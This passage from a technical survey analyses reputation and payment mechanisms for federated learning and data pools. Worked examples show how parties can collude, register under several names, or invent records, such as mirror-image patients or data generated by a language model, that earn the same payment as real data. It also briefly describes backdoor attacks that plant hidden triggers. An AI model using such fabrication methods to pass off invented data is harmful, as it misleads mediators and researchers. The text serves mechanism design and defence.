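Reputation worked very well against crude attacks. For example, the server took at most five rounds to remove parties that sent random updates. It didn't reliably identify parties that relabelled one digit, because nine-tenths of their data were correct. With 11 such attackers, the server could mistake the honest parties for attackers and remove them. The honest parties' accuracy stayed high only because they kept training alone, which gives about 91% on this easy task.

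### Recent designs and what they prove

*Robust Reputation-Driven Crowdsourced Federated Learning* (Bouchiha and Blanc, 2026) deals with attackers who disguise their updates as normal ones. The server first averages each update with its nearest neighbours, giving more weight to neighbours with good reputations. It then selects the updates that lie closest together. A party gains reputation if the server selects its update and that update is near the others. Bouchiha and Blanc say they measure trust by agreement with the consensus rather than by performance.

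Bouchiha and Blanc tested their method with 20 parties, 6 of them malicious, on clothing, traffic-sign and general photographs, with an uneven mix of images in each party's data. One attack ran throughout the 100 or 200 rounds of training. Two others, which plant a hidden trigger in the model, ran only from round 60 to round 80, so the attackers had time to build up a good record beforehand. They report that the method matched or beat existing defences. They also found that when they attached their reputation rule to other filters, the scores closely reflected how often each filter caught attackers and how often it rejected honest parties. Reputation therefore summarises the filter's decisions fairly, including its mistakes, so an attacker who gets past the filter 90% of the time will end up with a better reputation than an honest party that passes 70% of the time.

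All these experiments measure whether the server can keep bad updates out of the model. Cai, Xu and colleagues (2025) also address incentives in *A Reputation-Aware Defense Framework for Strategic Behaviors in Federated Learning*. They score each party on how well its updates agree with the overall direction, how consistently it behaves and how promptly it responds. They prove that honest participation is a Nash equilibrium under their payments. They also report better accuracy and fairness than existing methods on images, handwriting and intensive-care records, even when 60% of the parties behaved strategically.

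In their model, however, a dishonest party saves effort, for example by training for fewer steps or dropping out when rewards are low. Cai and colleagues explicitly exclude mislabelled data and random updates. The 60% is less surprising under this definition, since an undertrained update can still point in the right direction. Their theorem gives a hospital a reason to train properly, but not to use real patient data.

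Better evidence about each update takes longer to compute, and a reputation system needs that extra time in every round. Huang, Talbi and colleagues (2020), in *An Exploratory Analysis on Users' Contributions in Federated Learning*, compared ways of measuring contributions when some participants are malicious, and found a clear trade-off between how quickly a method runs and how well it reveals the damage.

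### When future income outweighs one lie

Whether a good reputation is worth keeping depends on what it will earn. Let $L$ be the amount per round that a party earns from the pool after its costs, and let $g$ be the extra gain from one lie. The mediator detects the lie with probability $p$ and then expels the party for good. A dollar in the next round is worth $\delta$ dollars today, where $\delta$ is below 1 because money now is better than money later and because the pool may close. The expected loss is $p(\delta L+\delta^2L+\dots)$, so the party should stay honest if

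$$g\;\le\;\frac{p\,\delta\,L}{1-\delta}.$$

Suppose the hospital that stands to gain $5,000 by hiding its rare cases earns $1,000 a year from the pool. If $\delta$ is 0.9 and detection is certain, the lie costs $9,000 in future income and the hospital stays honest. If the chance of detection is 50%, the expected loss falls to $4,500 and the lie pays. It also pays if detection is certain but $\delta$ is 0.8, because the future income is then worth only $4,000. If nobody can tell the false report from an honest one using the evidence, $p$ is zero and no amount of future income deters the lie.

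A moving average without expulsion is weaker still. In the three-round example, the lie cost $80 in later pay, or $65 when discounted to the time of the lie with $\delta=0.9$. If $\alpha$ were 0.95 instead of 0.5, the discounted loss would be only $25, because most of the loss would come many rounds later.

The calculation changes if everyone knows when the pool will end. With certain detection and $\delta=0.9$, a one-time chance to gain $5,000 by lying is worth taking if seven or fewer years remain after the current one. If the same chance comes up every year, the hospital does best to be honest until the last year and then lie, because it then has no later years in the pool to lose. A mediator can deter that final lie by holding back part of each payment until it has checked the last report, but only if the total held back, multiplied by the chance of detection, exceeds the gain from lying.

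### Returning under a new name

Expulsion is a weak threat if the party can register again. Suppose the hospital could return under another name and, after missing three years of income, earn its usual $1,000 a year again. Lying would then cost it only $2,439, even if detection were certain. A $2,600 deposit that the mediator keeps if a lie is detected would restore the incentive to be honest. Bouchiha and Blanc allow for such a deposit in their design.

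Low starting reputations have the same purpose, since a party that would earn little as a newcomer has a reason to keep its old name. In the influence-limit example, the party's reputation after its lie was 0.098, so starting again at 0.1 would gain it almost nothing. But a party can still do up to 0.2 units of damage under each new name, so it could do up to 2 units under ten names in succession. Resnick and Sami conclude from their lower bound that a system has to ignore everyone if it must withstand an unlimited number of names.

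Other designs are more lenient towards newcomers and therefore easier to exploit. In Kang and colleagues' simulation, every party starts with a reputation of 0.5, and the thresholds they discuss for excluding a party include 0.35 and 0.45. An excluded party could rejoin under a new name and immediately be above such a threshold, unless the mediator recognises it. Their scheme does require the mediator to check identities before admitting anyone.

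Bouchiha and Blanc's rule for updating reputation between tasks could even favour a new name. It lets reputations rise slowly and fall quickly, which makes it harder to recover from a lie, but it also gives past reputation less weight when a party has completed few tasks:

$$R'=\omega\psi R+(1-\omega\psi)\,S,\qquad \omega=\tanh(\lambda n/2).$$

This version of the formula applies to good results. $R$ is the party's old reputation, $S$ is its score in the latest task, $n$ is the number of tasks it has completed, and $\psi$ and $\lambda$ are settings. With $\psi=0.9$ and $\lambda=1$, a score of 0.9 raises a reputation of 0.5 to 0.54 for a party with ten completed tasks and to 0.73 for a party with one.

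Hospitals are easy to identify, so a pool of hospitals can keep expelled members out by checking who applies. A project that recruits anonymous phones has to rely on deposits or a long probation, which also discourage honest newcomers.

### Honest parties with unusual data

A reputation based on agreement penalises anyone whose data differ from the majority's, and the penalty grows over time. Suppose ten hospitals use Xu and Lyu's rule, starting with equal reputations. Nine always send updates in the same direction. The tenth treats much older patients, and its updates are at right angles to the others'. In the first round, its similarity to the combined update is 0.11, compared with 0.99 for the rest. This lowers its weight in the next combined update, which lowers its similarity further. Its reputation falls below the threshold within five rounds, about as quickly as those of the parties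 that sent random numbers in Xu and Lyu's experiment.

Real updates will usually overlap more than this. In one of Xu and Lyu's tests, ten parties held different numbers of digit classes, and their average accuracy was 53% when they trained alone and 73% with the reputation scheme. So parties with a narrow range of data can still gain from taking part. But the scheme gave the best models to the parties that already did best alone, which is what Xu and Lyu mean by fairness. They do not resolve how a server could tell a party that relabels one digit from an honest one with little or poor data.

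Wrongful expulsion also weakens the reason to be honest. If the mediator expels an honest hospital with probability $q$ each year, the condition for honesty becomes

$$g\;\le\;\frac{(p-q)\,\delta\,L}{1-\delta(1-q)}.$$

With $L=\$1{,}000$, $\delta=0.9$ and a 50% chance of detecting a lie, the right-hand side is $4,500 if the mediator never makes this mistake. If the mediator has a 10% chance each year of wrongly expelling the hospital, it drops to $1,895. So a hospital with unusual patients has less to lose by lying, and it can reduce its risk of expulsion by altering its data to look more typical.

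Trusted test data offer the best protection. Under Radanovic and Faltings's rule, a party gains reputation by improving predictions, even if no other party agrees with it. The hospital with older patients would do well as long as the test set includes enough older patients.

*Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* proposes a different system for users who repeatedly decide whether to deal with one another. The system limits the damage from each malicious or incompetent user. This limit holds for every group of honest users at the same time, so groups with incompatible preferences can coexist. Hospitals could use such a system to choose partners with similar patients. The system is harder to apply to a single joint model, where the mediator has to decide how much weight each group gets.

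## Collusion, duplicate identities and shared errors

When a mediator compares parties' reports only with each other, the parties can often earn more by agreeing on a lie. In the coin example, A has two flips, B has one, and each earns the PMI of the two reports. Suppose they agree that A will always report two heads and B will always report one, whatever they saw. Each then earns 0.405 every time, compared with an average of about 0.087 if both are honest. Neither gains by breaking the agreement alone. If B is sure to report heads, for example, A earns the most by reporting two heads, because that report makes heads look most likely for B.

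Inventing extra flips raises the score further. If A reports $n$ heads and B reports $m$, both score

$$\log\frac{(n+1)(m+1)}{n+m+1},$$

which has no upper limit. With 100 invented heads each, they score 3.93, while honest parties with 100 real flips each average about 1.6. Under Mechanism 1, with the earlier limit of four flips, A would report four heads and both parties would collect the full $100. Honest reports of two flips and one flip earn $73.68 on average.

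Chen and colleagues state that the expected payment equals the mutual information between the reported datasets. Reports that never vary have a mutual information of zero, so the statement cannot cover this case. It holds only if the reports follow the distribution that the mediator assumes. Write $p$ for that distribution and $r$ for the real distribution of the two reports $a$ and $b$. The average score is

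$$I_r(a;b)-\mathrm{KL}\big(r(a,b)\,\|\,p(a,b)\big)+\mathrm{KL}\big(r(a)\,\|\,p(a)\big)+\mathrm{KL}\big(r(b)\,\|\,p(b)\big).$$

The last two terms raise the score when each report is unlikely under the mediator's model, and the second term lowers it when the pair is unlikely. The model gives two heads from A a probability of 1/3, one head from B 1/2, and both reports together 1/4. The score is therefore log 3 + log 2 − log 4, or 0.405. If B is honest, the last term is zero and the second term subtracts at least as much as A gains from the third, so A cannot profit alone.

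Kong and Schoenebeck acknowledge that no payment for a single forecasting task can make honesty the best-paid equilibrium, because two forecasters can always pretend to know the outcome. Their rule pays the most when both pretend to be certain of an unlikely outcome. If 10% of start-ups succeed, two forecasters who both claim to be sure of success receive log 10, or 2.30, each. Honest forecasters would average at most 0.33, even if they foresaw every outcome perfectly.

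The agreement can also be profitable when some parties don't join it. Suppose a third party, C, has one flip and reports it honestly, and the mediator compares each party's report with those of the other two.

| Party | Average score if all are honest | Average score if A and B always report heads |
|---|---:|---:|
| A (two flips) | 0.137 | 0.241 |
| B (one flip) | 0.106 | 0.326 |
| C (one flip, honest) | 0.106 | −0.223 |

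If C finds out, it earns the most by reporting heads as well.

### Lies that change from task to task

Repeating the task makes collusion harder. Under Kong and Schoenebeck's payment for repeated forecasts, on which Chen and colleagues based Mechanism 2, forecasters earn nothing extra by giving the same answer every time. They also cannot follow an agreed list of answers, because each gets the tasks in a separate random order and does not know which task the other is working on. Given at least two tasks, conditional independence and some technical conditions on the prior, honest reporting earns strictly more than any other joint strategy, except one in which both forecasters relabel all the outcomes in the same way.

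The tasks in Mechanism 2 are days, which come in the same order for everyone, so the parties can agree in advance what to report on each day. The table gives the average payment to each party in the coin example, out of a maximum of $100.

| What A and B report | Average payment |
|---|---:|
| Their real flips | $69.80 |
| Heads every day | $67.16 |
| Heads and tails on alternate days | $85.60 |

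The alternating lie earns more because the mechanism rewards reports that agree with each other on the same day and disagree with the next day's.

### What a hidden test set prevents

A genuine test set that no party has seen removes the gain from agreeing on a false answer. If the mediator scores A against one hidden flip and A always reports two heads, A earns 0.405 half the time and loses 0.693 the other half, for an average of −0.144 regardless of what B reports.

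Sim and colleagues extend this argument to fair shares. Shapley values add up to the score of the whole pool, and the theorem about a single party's dataset also applies to the pool if it is treated as one party's data. So no set of false reports can have a higher expected total than the honest ones. They add that honesty is a *Schelling point*, an option that people can settle on without talking because it stands out, and conclude that every party would prefer the honest equilibrium.

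But a lower total does not mean everyone is worse off. Suppose three hospitals each have 96 blood pressure readings, the mediator has another 96 for testing, and the prior and the spread of readings are the same as before. The first two hospitals secretly exchange their data, and each submits both datasets as its own.

| Hospital | Expected Shapley value, honest | Expected Shapley value after the exchange |
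|---|---:|---:|
| First | 0.489 | 0.496 |
| Second | 0.489 | 0.496 |
| Third | 0.489 | 0.461 |
| Total | 1.467 | 1.453 |

The double-counted patients make the pooled model overconfident, so the total falls. The third hospital loses twice as much as the total does, because its data now add less to any group that includes one of the others. Half of its loss goes to the two that cheated. If the mediator detected the copies and deleted them, the total would stay at 1.467 and the pair would earn even more, 0.502 each.

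The gain is only about 1.5%, and privacy law might forbid the exchange, but the example still shows that a subgroup can prefer another arrangement to honesty. The argument about coordination is also weak for small pools. Sim and colleagues expect the parties to discuss the prior and the model before they start, so hospitals could negotiate an exchange as well.

The largest-total argument also requires the mediator to have its own test data. If the mediator instead uses slices of the parties' reports as test data, parties that agree on a lie supply false test records that match it.

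### Agreement without observing anything

Parties can also make their reports agree without talking to each other, by copying the same source. Suppose a website publishes one flip of an unrelated coin. If A reports that result twice and B reports it once, both score 0.405, as they did by always reporting heads. But these reports vary from one project to the next, so the mediator cannot detect the lie by noticing that the reports are always the same. Under Mechanism 2, with a new published flip every day, each party would average $76.38, compared with $69.80 for reporting honestly. Hospitals could do the same by copying records from the same public heart-disease dataset and reporting them as their own patients' data.

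Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, study this problem using the example of students who grade each other's essays. Judging an essay properly takes effort, but anyone can see its length and formatting at a glance. If all the students grade by length, their grades agree perfectly without anyone having to read the essays.

They prove that no payment rule based only on the students' reports can prevent this without knowledge of how the grades are distributed. Suppose a rule pays at least as well for signals with one distribution as for signals with another. In some possible class, the low-effort signal has the first distribution and careful grades have the second, so students earn at least as much by reporting the low-effort signal. Even if the two distributions are identical, students are better off with the low-effort signal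 because it saves them work.

This theorem doesn't cover PMI payments, because the mediator knows the model and the prior, but the coin example shows that they remain vulnerable even so. Faltings notes that payments based on mutual information can reward detailed answers more than simple ones, which should discourage graders from judging work by its length. It doesn't discourage participants from submitting a public dataset, which can be as detailed as their real data.

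Gao and colleagues' solution is to check some of the reports against trusted ones, such as a teaching assistant's grades, and to pay a fixed amount for the rest. Let $c$ be the cost of careful work, and let $y_h$ and $y_l$ be the average payments for a checked report after careful work and after a glance. Careful, honest grading is a dominant strategy if the probability of a check is at least

$$p=\frac{c}{y_h-y_l}.$$

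If careful reading costs a student $2, and a checked grade earns $12 on average after careful reading and $2 after a glance, checking 20% of the grades is enough.

Gao and colleagues prove that peer comparison does not reduce the number of checks needed in any of the mechanisms they examined (in one family, under a symmetry condition on the scoring rule). To make honesty the best equilibrium for everyone, those mechanisms need at least as many checks as the fixed payment needs to make honesty a dominant strategy. If a student expects everyone else to grade by length, they lose the reward for agreement by reading carefully, so the checks have to make up for that loss as well as the effort of reading.

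### Errors that honest parties share

Honest datasets can also agree because they share an error. Suppose two hospitals each measure the blood pressure of 100 patients, and some monitors read 5 units too high. The PMI formula assumes that the two datasets are related only through the true mean, but if both hospitals use faulty monitors, the datasets are also related through the shared error.

| Monitors | Average score of each hospital |
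|---|---:|
| Both accurate | 1.29 |
| Both read 5 too high | 1.41 |
| One accurate, one reads 5 too high | −0.18 |

Two hospitals with the same fault earn more than two with accurate monitors, although their pooled estimate is 4.9 too high. If only one hospital's monitor is faulty, the other could raise its average score from −0.18 to 1.41 by adding 5 to every reading, so the rule rewards it for copying the error. A hidden test set prevents this only if the mediator measured the test patients with a monitor that does not have this fault.

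If the mediator follows Chen and colleagues' advice and adds the unknown shared offset to the model parameters, honest reporting is optimal again, but the readings reveal only the sum of the true mean and the offset. If the prior standard deviations are 5 for the offset and 10 for the mean, no number of readings can reduce the standard deviation of the estimated mean below about 4.5. To reduce it further, the hospitals would need a reading from an independently calibrated monitor.

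Labels can share errors in the same way. If three hospitals use the same software to interpret heart tracings, they will appear to confirm each other's labels even when the software is wrong.

### One party under several names

The proof for peer comparison depends on each verified party submitting only one dataset, because it assumes that no party can control the others' data. A party with two accounts supplies some of the data its own reports are compared against, so it can collude with itself.

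Duplicate identities are a bigger problem when payments are never negative. Mechanism 1 pays even a party with no data, and Chen and colleagues warn that such a party can collect more by opening more accounts. With a fixed budget, each new account also reduces the maximum that honest parties can earn.

If the mediator scores each account separately against a hidden test set, extra accounts do not change anyone's score, but the mediator pays for the same data once for each account. When A has seen two heads, it expects to be paid 0.131 if it submits both flips under one account and 0.262 if it submits both under each of two accounts.

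Paying by Shapley value reduces the payment for redundant data, but a party can still gain by registering copies of its data under extra names. *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games* (Han, Wooldridge and colleagues, 2020) analyses scores with diminishing returns, where a copy adds nothing to a group that already has the original. It proves that a party never lowers its total Shapley value by registering a second time with a copy of its data, and may raise it. In the paper's three-party example, one party adds 3 to the score on its own, an average of 2 when it joins one other party, and 1 when it joins both. That party's Shapley value is 2 under one name and 2.33 under two. By the paper's general formula, the total is 2.82 under ten names and approaches 3, the value of the party's data alone, as it adds more names.

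In the same example, the Banzhaf value, which weights all groups equally, gives a hospital a total of 2 whether it uses one name or two. The total falls to 1.5 with three names and 0.04 with ten. Leave-one-out pays nothing for data that has a copy. These rules treat a cheat's copies the same as data from honest hospitals that happen to hold the same records, so they would cut the honest hospitals' pay too.

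Han and colleagues assume that copies leave the score unchanged, but under PMI they count as new evidence and usually lower it slightly. The next table therefore uses PMI directly to calculate the first hospital's expected total when two hospitals have 96 readings each and the test set is the same size.

| How the first hospital registers | Shapley | Banzhaf |
|---|---:|---:|
| One name | 0.705 | 0.705 |
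| Two names, half of the patients under each | 0.849 | 0.705 |
| Two names, all of the patients under both | 0.870 | 0.681 |

The hospital gains 20% under the Shapley value by dividing its real records between two names, without copying or inventing any. Splitting in two doesn't change its total under the Banzhaf value, because two parties' Banzhaf values always add up to what they would receive if they merged.

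The Banzhaf value also meets Sim and colleagues' conditions for fairness and truthfulness, since it is a semivalue with a positive weight for every group size. But Banzhaf values do not generally add up to the score of the whole pool, so the largest-total argument does not apply. Sim and colleagues mention Han and colleagues' robust variant of the Shapley value as another option. Under it, a party earns less in total by cloning itself than by registering once, but this guarantee does not cover a hospital that divides its records without copying them.

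Checking business registrations, as Sim and colleagues suggest, would stop a participant from inventing a hospital. But a company that owns three registered hospitals could still divide or copy its data among them.

### Whether people and algorithms settle on honesty

Experiments with people have given mixed results. Gao and colleagues cite three studies in which participants reported truthfully under peer-prediction payments and a 2014 study in which participants colluded on uninformative answers. They also report that the fixed payment with spot checks worked well over three years of peer grading in a large class.

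Faltings describes several practical successes. In the ESP game, which collected image labels, players scored points by choosing the same word as an unseen partner. They could have agreed to type "horse" for every picture, so the game banned overly general words. A related payment rule, the peer truth serum, worked for labelling data, and a later version improved peer grading. According to Faltings, nobody has used the original peer-prediction method in practice, because everyone would have to share the same beliefs and the mediator would have to know them. PMI payments require similar agreement about the prior and the model.

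For software agents, Faltings cites a theoretical result from 2022 about *no-regret* learning algorithms, which over time earn on average about as much as the best fixed strategy would have. A family of these algorithms learns to report truthfully under *correlated agreement*, a rule that pays for related answers to the same task and reduces the payment for related answers to different tasks. The result depends on many repetitions, and hospitals that pool their records only once cannot learn from experience.

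Most of this evidence concerns short answers such as labels and grades. Faltings considers the lack of empirical evaluation the field's main weakness, and many of the mechanisms in his survey have never been tested on real data.

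## False data that a payment rule cannot detect

Even when all its partners are honest, a party can submit some kinds of false data without lowering its payment. In the simplest case, it invents records that lead the mediator to the same posterior as its real ones would.

### Invented patients with the right totals

Suppose a hospital contributes to a linear regression that predicts blood pressure from age. Zheng, Qi and colleagues give the posterior for such a model. If the prior has mean $\mu_0$ and covariance $\Sigma_0$, and readings vary around the regression line with variance $\sigma^2$, the posterior has

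$$\Sigma^{-1}=\Sigma_0^{-1}+\frac{X^\top X}{\sigma^2},\qquad \mu=\Sigma\left(\Sigma_0^{-1}\mu_0+\frac{X^\top y}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

Here $y$ lists the blood pressures, and $X$ has a column of ones and a column of ages. The data affect the posterior only through $X^\top X$ and $X^\top y$. These contain five distinct numbers: the number of patients, the sum of the ages, the sum of the squared ages, the sum of the blood pressures, and the sum of each patient's age times their blood pressure.

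| Real age | Real blood pressure | Invented age | Invented blood pressure |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 40 | 120 | 80 | 150 |
| 50 | 135 | 70 | 135 |
| 60 | 130 | 60 | 140 |
| 90 | 155 | 30 | 115 |

In both datasets, the ages add up to 240, the blood pressures to 540, the squared ages to 15,800, and the products of age and blood pressure to 33,300. No invented patient matches a real one, but the mediator reaches the same posterior from either dataset, whatever its prior. Under PMI, it therefore pays the same for both, whichever partner or test set it scores them against.

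Replacing every value with its mirror image around the average produces the invented patients. The average age is 60, so a 40-year-old patient becomes an 80-year-old. This works for any number of patients and measurements, and there are less obvious ways to invent the data. With 13 measurements per patient, the posterior depends on 119 totals, while a dataset of 300 patients contains 4,200 values. Logistic regression has no such short list of totals, but the normal approximation to its posterior also reduces the data to 119 numbers, the entries of a mean and a covariance matrix.

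Chen and colleagues suggest that a party may find it hard to construct a false dataset with the right posterior, but in linear regression this takes only a few lines of arithmetic. Their assumptions also rule out the ideal rule they describe, which would pay strictly less for every false dataset. Under conditional independence, a hospital that holds the real table above expects the same data from its partners as a hospital that observed the other table. Any report therefore earns both hospitals the same on average. If a rule made the first hospital strictly prefer to submit the first table, the second hospital would also prefer to submit that table, even though it would be false data coming from the second hospital.

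The invented patients don't harm this regression, but they could mislead anyone who used their records for another purpose. If blood pressure rises faster in old age among the real patients, it rises more slowly in old age among their mirror images, so a researcher who later fitted a curve to the pooled records would find the wrong shape.

Zheng, Qi and colleagues point out that a party worried about privacy could submit only its posterior mean and covariance, and the mediator could still compute the party's PMI. This protects patients' privacy, but the mediator has no records to inspect.

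### Paying a party that has no data

A party can also earn money without any data if payments are never negative. Suppose the mediator in the coin example accepts at most two flips from A, so scores range from −0.693 to 0.405. Mechanism 1 rescales these scores to payments between $0 and $100. An entry fee is a possible remedy, and the last column of the table shows the payments minus a $65 fee.

| What A saw | What A reports | Average payment | After a $65 fee |
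|---|---|---:|---:|
| Two flips alike | Both flips | $75.00 | $10.00 |
| One head and one tail | Both flips | $63.09 | −$1.91 |
| Nothing | One head and one tail | $63.09 | −$1.91 |
| Nothing | Two heads | $50.00 | −$15.00 |

An honest party's two flips match two-thirds of the time, so it receives $71.03 on average. An impostor that invents one head and one tail is certain to get $63.09 without doing any work, because this report leaves the forecast for B at 50% and so scores zero whatever B has.

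Chen and colleagues attribute the problem to their requirement that no payment be negative. The requirement encourages parties that want to earn money from their data, but it also rewards adversaries that have no data. Chen and colleagues leave this trade-off to future work.

An entry fee is the most direct answer. It does not depend on the report, so honest reporting still earns the most. Let $a=B/(n(R-L))$ be the number of dollars per unit of score, $I$ the mutual information between an honest party's data and the others', and $c$ the cost of collecting the data. An impostor earns $-aL$ and an honest party averages $a(I-L)-c$, so a fee $F$ separates them only if

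$$-aL\;<\;F\;<\;a(I-L)-c.$$

Such a fee exists only if $aI>c$. In the coin example, $aI$ is $7.94, so an honest party's costs must be lower than that. In the earlier example of hospitals with 300, 200 and 200 patients, the limit is at most 11 cents.

The mediator can make more room for a fee by increasing the payments. If it multiplies every payment by ten, $aI$ rises to $79.40, but the fee has to be more than $630. An honest party that has seen two heads then loses the whole fee whenever B has tails, which it expects to happen a quarter of the time. A small hospital might refuse that risk.

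The mediator also has to charge the $65 fee before the parties collect their data. If they can look at their data before deciding whether to pay, those with one head and one tail will not take part. The mediator will then receive only pairs of matching flips, and if it treats these as a representative sample, it will overestimate how biased coins are.

A refundable deposit that a party loses when its score is negative works even worse. The impostor's score is always zero, so it never loses the deposit, while an honest party with two heads loses it a quarter of the time. If the deposit is larger than $47.64, that honest party does better by reporting one head and one tail, as the impostor does.

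Fines based on an audit are more promising. Suppose the mediator audits one party in ten and always recognises invented flips. If it takes back the payment from any impostor it catches and charges a further $568, the impostor's expected profit falls to zero. Even if the mediator wrongly penalised 2% of all honest parties, honest parties would still earn about $58 each on average. But the audit must rely on evidence from outside the payment rule, because an honest party with one head and one tail submits the same report as the impostor.

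All these calculations assume that the other parties have real data. *Incentivizing Truthful Data Contributions in a Marketplace for Mean Estimation* (2025) considers what happens if they have collected nothing. Their reports then contain no information about the true mean, so a payment rule cannot use them to check whether another party's readings are real. The paper assumes that parties care about the worst case, in which a party that draws numbers from any normal distribution receives the same payment as it would for real readings. Making up the numbers also saves the cost of collection, so the party's best response is to collect nothing either.

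### When a party knows more than the mediator

An honest party may know more than its dataset shows, which can give it a reason to alter its report. Zheng, Qi and colleagues prove two results about the limits of payment rules in this situation.

The first, mentioned earlier, is that honesty can be best for a party that knows the true parameters $\theta$ only if every report earns the same expected payment. To prove it, write $U(d,T)$ for the payment when a party reports $d$ and the test set is $T$. Once the party knows that $\theta=\gamma$, its expected payment no longer depends on the records it holds. Honesty is therefore best for a party that holds $d$ if, for every other dataset $d'$,

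$$\mathbb{E}\big[U(d',T)\mid\gamma\big]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}\big[U(d,T)\mid\gamma\big].$$

The rule must also make honesty best for a party that knows the same $\gamma$ but holds $d'$. This requires the opposite inequality, so the two sides must be equal.

PMI payments vary with the reported data, so a party that knows $\theta$ can profit from lying. Suppose A has seen two heads, knows that the coin lands heads 90% of the time, and will be scored against one hidden flip. An honest report implies a 75% chance of heads and has an expected score of 0.296. If A reports eight heads, the implied chance is 90% and the expected score is 0.368. A would do best to report eight heads even if it had seen two tails. The invented flips also give the mediator a better forecast than the real flips would.

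The second result concerns knowledge that a party cannot include in its report. Suppose two hospitals have 96 patients each, and each hospital's blood pressure monitors may read too high or too low. Each hospital knows the size of its own monitors' error, but the mediator doesn't, and the hospital has no way to report it. The prior and the spread of readings are the same as in the earlier blood pressure examples.

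| Hospital | Average reading | What it knows about its monitors | Its estimate of the test patients' mean |
|---|---:|---|---:|
| North | 135 | Accurate | 134.8, standard deviation 2 |
| South | 130 | Read 4.8 too low | 134.8, standard deviation 2 |

Both hospitals have the same beliefs about the test set, so any given report has the same expected payment for both. If North's readings had a higher expected payment than South's, South would gain by reporting North's readings instead of its own, and vice versa. To keep both hospitals honest, the rule must therefore give both sets of readings the same expected payment.

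The same argument works for any two datasets of equal size and for every possible monitor error. Let $\bar U(d,w)$ be the expected payment for reporting $d$ when the test patients' true mean is $w$, and let $s$ be the standard deviation of the hospital's estimate. For every value of $m$,

$$\int\big[\bar U(d,w)-\bar U(d',w)\big]\,\mathcal N(w\mid m,s^2)\,dw=0.$$

If payments are bounded, this is possible only if the two expected payments are equal for every $w$ (except at isolated values that do not affect the average). A truthful rule can therefore depend on the test data and the number of readings a hospital submits, but not on the average of those readings, which is what the pool wants to know.

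If the mediator used ordinary PMI payments and assumed all monitors were accurate, South would have a reason to alter its data. If the test set also has 96 patients, South could raise its expected score by 1.41 by adding 5 to every reading. The altered readings would also predict the test patients' readings better than South's real readings would.

Asking hospitals to declare their monitor errors solves part of this problem. South can then report an average of 130 and an error of 4.8, and no other report will earn more on average. But it would earn just as much by reporting an average of 135 from accurate monitors, because the mediator would draw the same conclusion about the test patients. The payment therefore encourages South to state its estimate honestly, but not to submit its actual readings.

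### Informative data and genuine data

In each of these examples, the expected payment for a report depends on what the party believes about the comparison data, not on how it formed that belief. PMI rewards *informative* data, meaning data that help predict other data. Data are *genuine* only if they record what someone observed. A's eight invented heads are informative but not genuine.

Sim and colleagues accept this consequence. Because their definition of a true dataset depends on what a party knows, they conclude that records generated by a machine-learning model are not necessarily untruthful. For example, a hospital that knows rotating an image doesn't change the blood cell's type can truthfully add rotated copies, even though nobody took those pictures.

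By the data-processing inequality, generated records can add information only if the generator draws on something beyond the party's own data. A hospital might, for example, have 96 readings that average 135, with the same prior and spread as before and a test set of 96 patients.

| Hospital's report | Expected score |
|---|---:|
| 96 real readings | 0.92 |
| Real readings, each submitted twice | 0.90 |
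| Real readings plus 96 generated from a normal curve fitted to them | 0.82 |
| 96 generated readings, adjusted to average exactly 135 | 0.92 |

Adding generated readings lowers the score more than copying does, because the generated readings have new random errors and the mediator treats them as new evidence. But if the hospital replaces all its readings with generated ones that have the same average as the real ones, the score doesn't change. PMI therefore discourages the hospital from padding its dataset, but not from replacing it with invented data.

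A party with no data can earn money by using a generator that draws on outside knowledge. Suppose a medical journal reports that 96 patients had an average blood pressure of 135, and the mediator's prior does not account for this study. A company with no patients can invent 96 readings with that average and expect a score of 0.92, the same as a hospital that measured 96 patients. For a linear regression on age, the company would also need the average age, the standard deviations and the correlation, which such studies often publish. A language model trained on medical literature could also produce informative records, and the source of their information would be harder to trace.

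A mediator might reasonably pay for this information, since it improves the model, but it should not treat the records as new observations. If two companies each invent 96 readings from the same study, the mediator will think it has data from 192 patients. It will calculate a standard deviation of 1.43 for its estimate of the mean, when the correct figure is 2. Several parties that used the same language model to invent data could mislead the mediator in the same way, and would also repeat the language model's mistakes. Invented readings also cannot be used to check whether the published result still holds, because they can only repeat it.

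The 2025 evidence on generated data comes from experiments in which researchers played the dishonest party. In the tests by Clinton and colleagues described earlier, small models with about a billion parameters each generated data from the party's own records, and their output differed measurably from the real data.

The reported losses show roughly how large the difference was. The loss is the squared gap between two datasets' shares of records below a given value. If half of a party's records are generated, and the generator's share is wrong by $g$, the combined share is wrong by $g/2$, which adds about $g^2/4$ to the loss. The increases in loss therefore mean that the generated shares were typically wrong by at least 11 percentage points in the larger flower test and at least 4 points in the larger question test. Because the penalty depends on the square of this error, a generator ten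 times as accurate would receive about a hundredth of the penalty, and a sufficiently accurate one could lower the party's loss.

Neither Clinton and colleagues nor Sim and colleagues describe a real pool in which someone passed off generated records as collected ones. The falsified clinical trials described earlier show that people will invent patient records for money, but they don't show whether people now use generators to do this, or how often.

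Sim and colleagues propose that the mediator generate the extra records itself. It would promise in advance to add useful variations to every party's data before calculating the payments, for example by rotating images or training a generator on each dataset. A party would then have no reason to add such records itself. This works for generators that use only a party's own data, because the mediator can run them just as well. It doesn't stop a party from submitting invented records based on a study or model that the mediator does not know about.

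## What outside verification of data can establish

A payment rule cannot distinguish invented records from real ones that lead to the same conclusions, so a mediator that needs genuine data must find other evidence. Most of the available checks prove that a computer performed a certain calculation on a certain file, but not that the file describes real events.

The hospital described at the start has 200 patients and invents another 100. The table lists what each check could establish about its 300 records.

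| Check | What goes in | What it proves | What stays unproved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | The dataset | The party has not changed the dataset since committing to it | Whether the records were true to begin with |
| Proof of training | A committed dataset and model | Training on this dataset produced this model | Whether the records are true |
| Trusted hardware | A program and a file | This program ran on this file | Whether the file is true |
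| Signed sensor readings | Readings from a device with a secret key | This device produced these numbers | Whom the device measured |
| Statistical detection | The records, and usually real ones for comparison | Nothing for certain; it gives grounds for suspicion | Whether odd records are false and ordinary ones true |
| Audit | A sample of records and the original files | The sample matches the files | Whether the files are true and the other records match |

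### Commitments and proofs of training

A *commitment* works like the cryptographic fingerprint that a mediator can publish for its test set, but it includes a secret random number so that it reveals nothing about the data. If every hospital commits to its data before the mediator publishes any test records, no hospital can tailor its data to those records. But a hospital can also commit to 100 invented patients, and the commitment then proves only that the hospital hasn't changed the invented data since.

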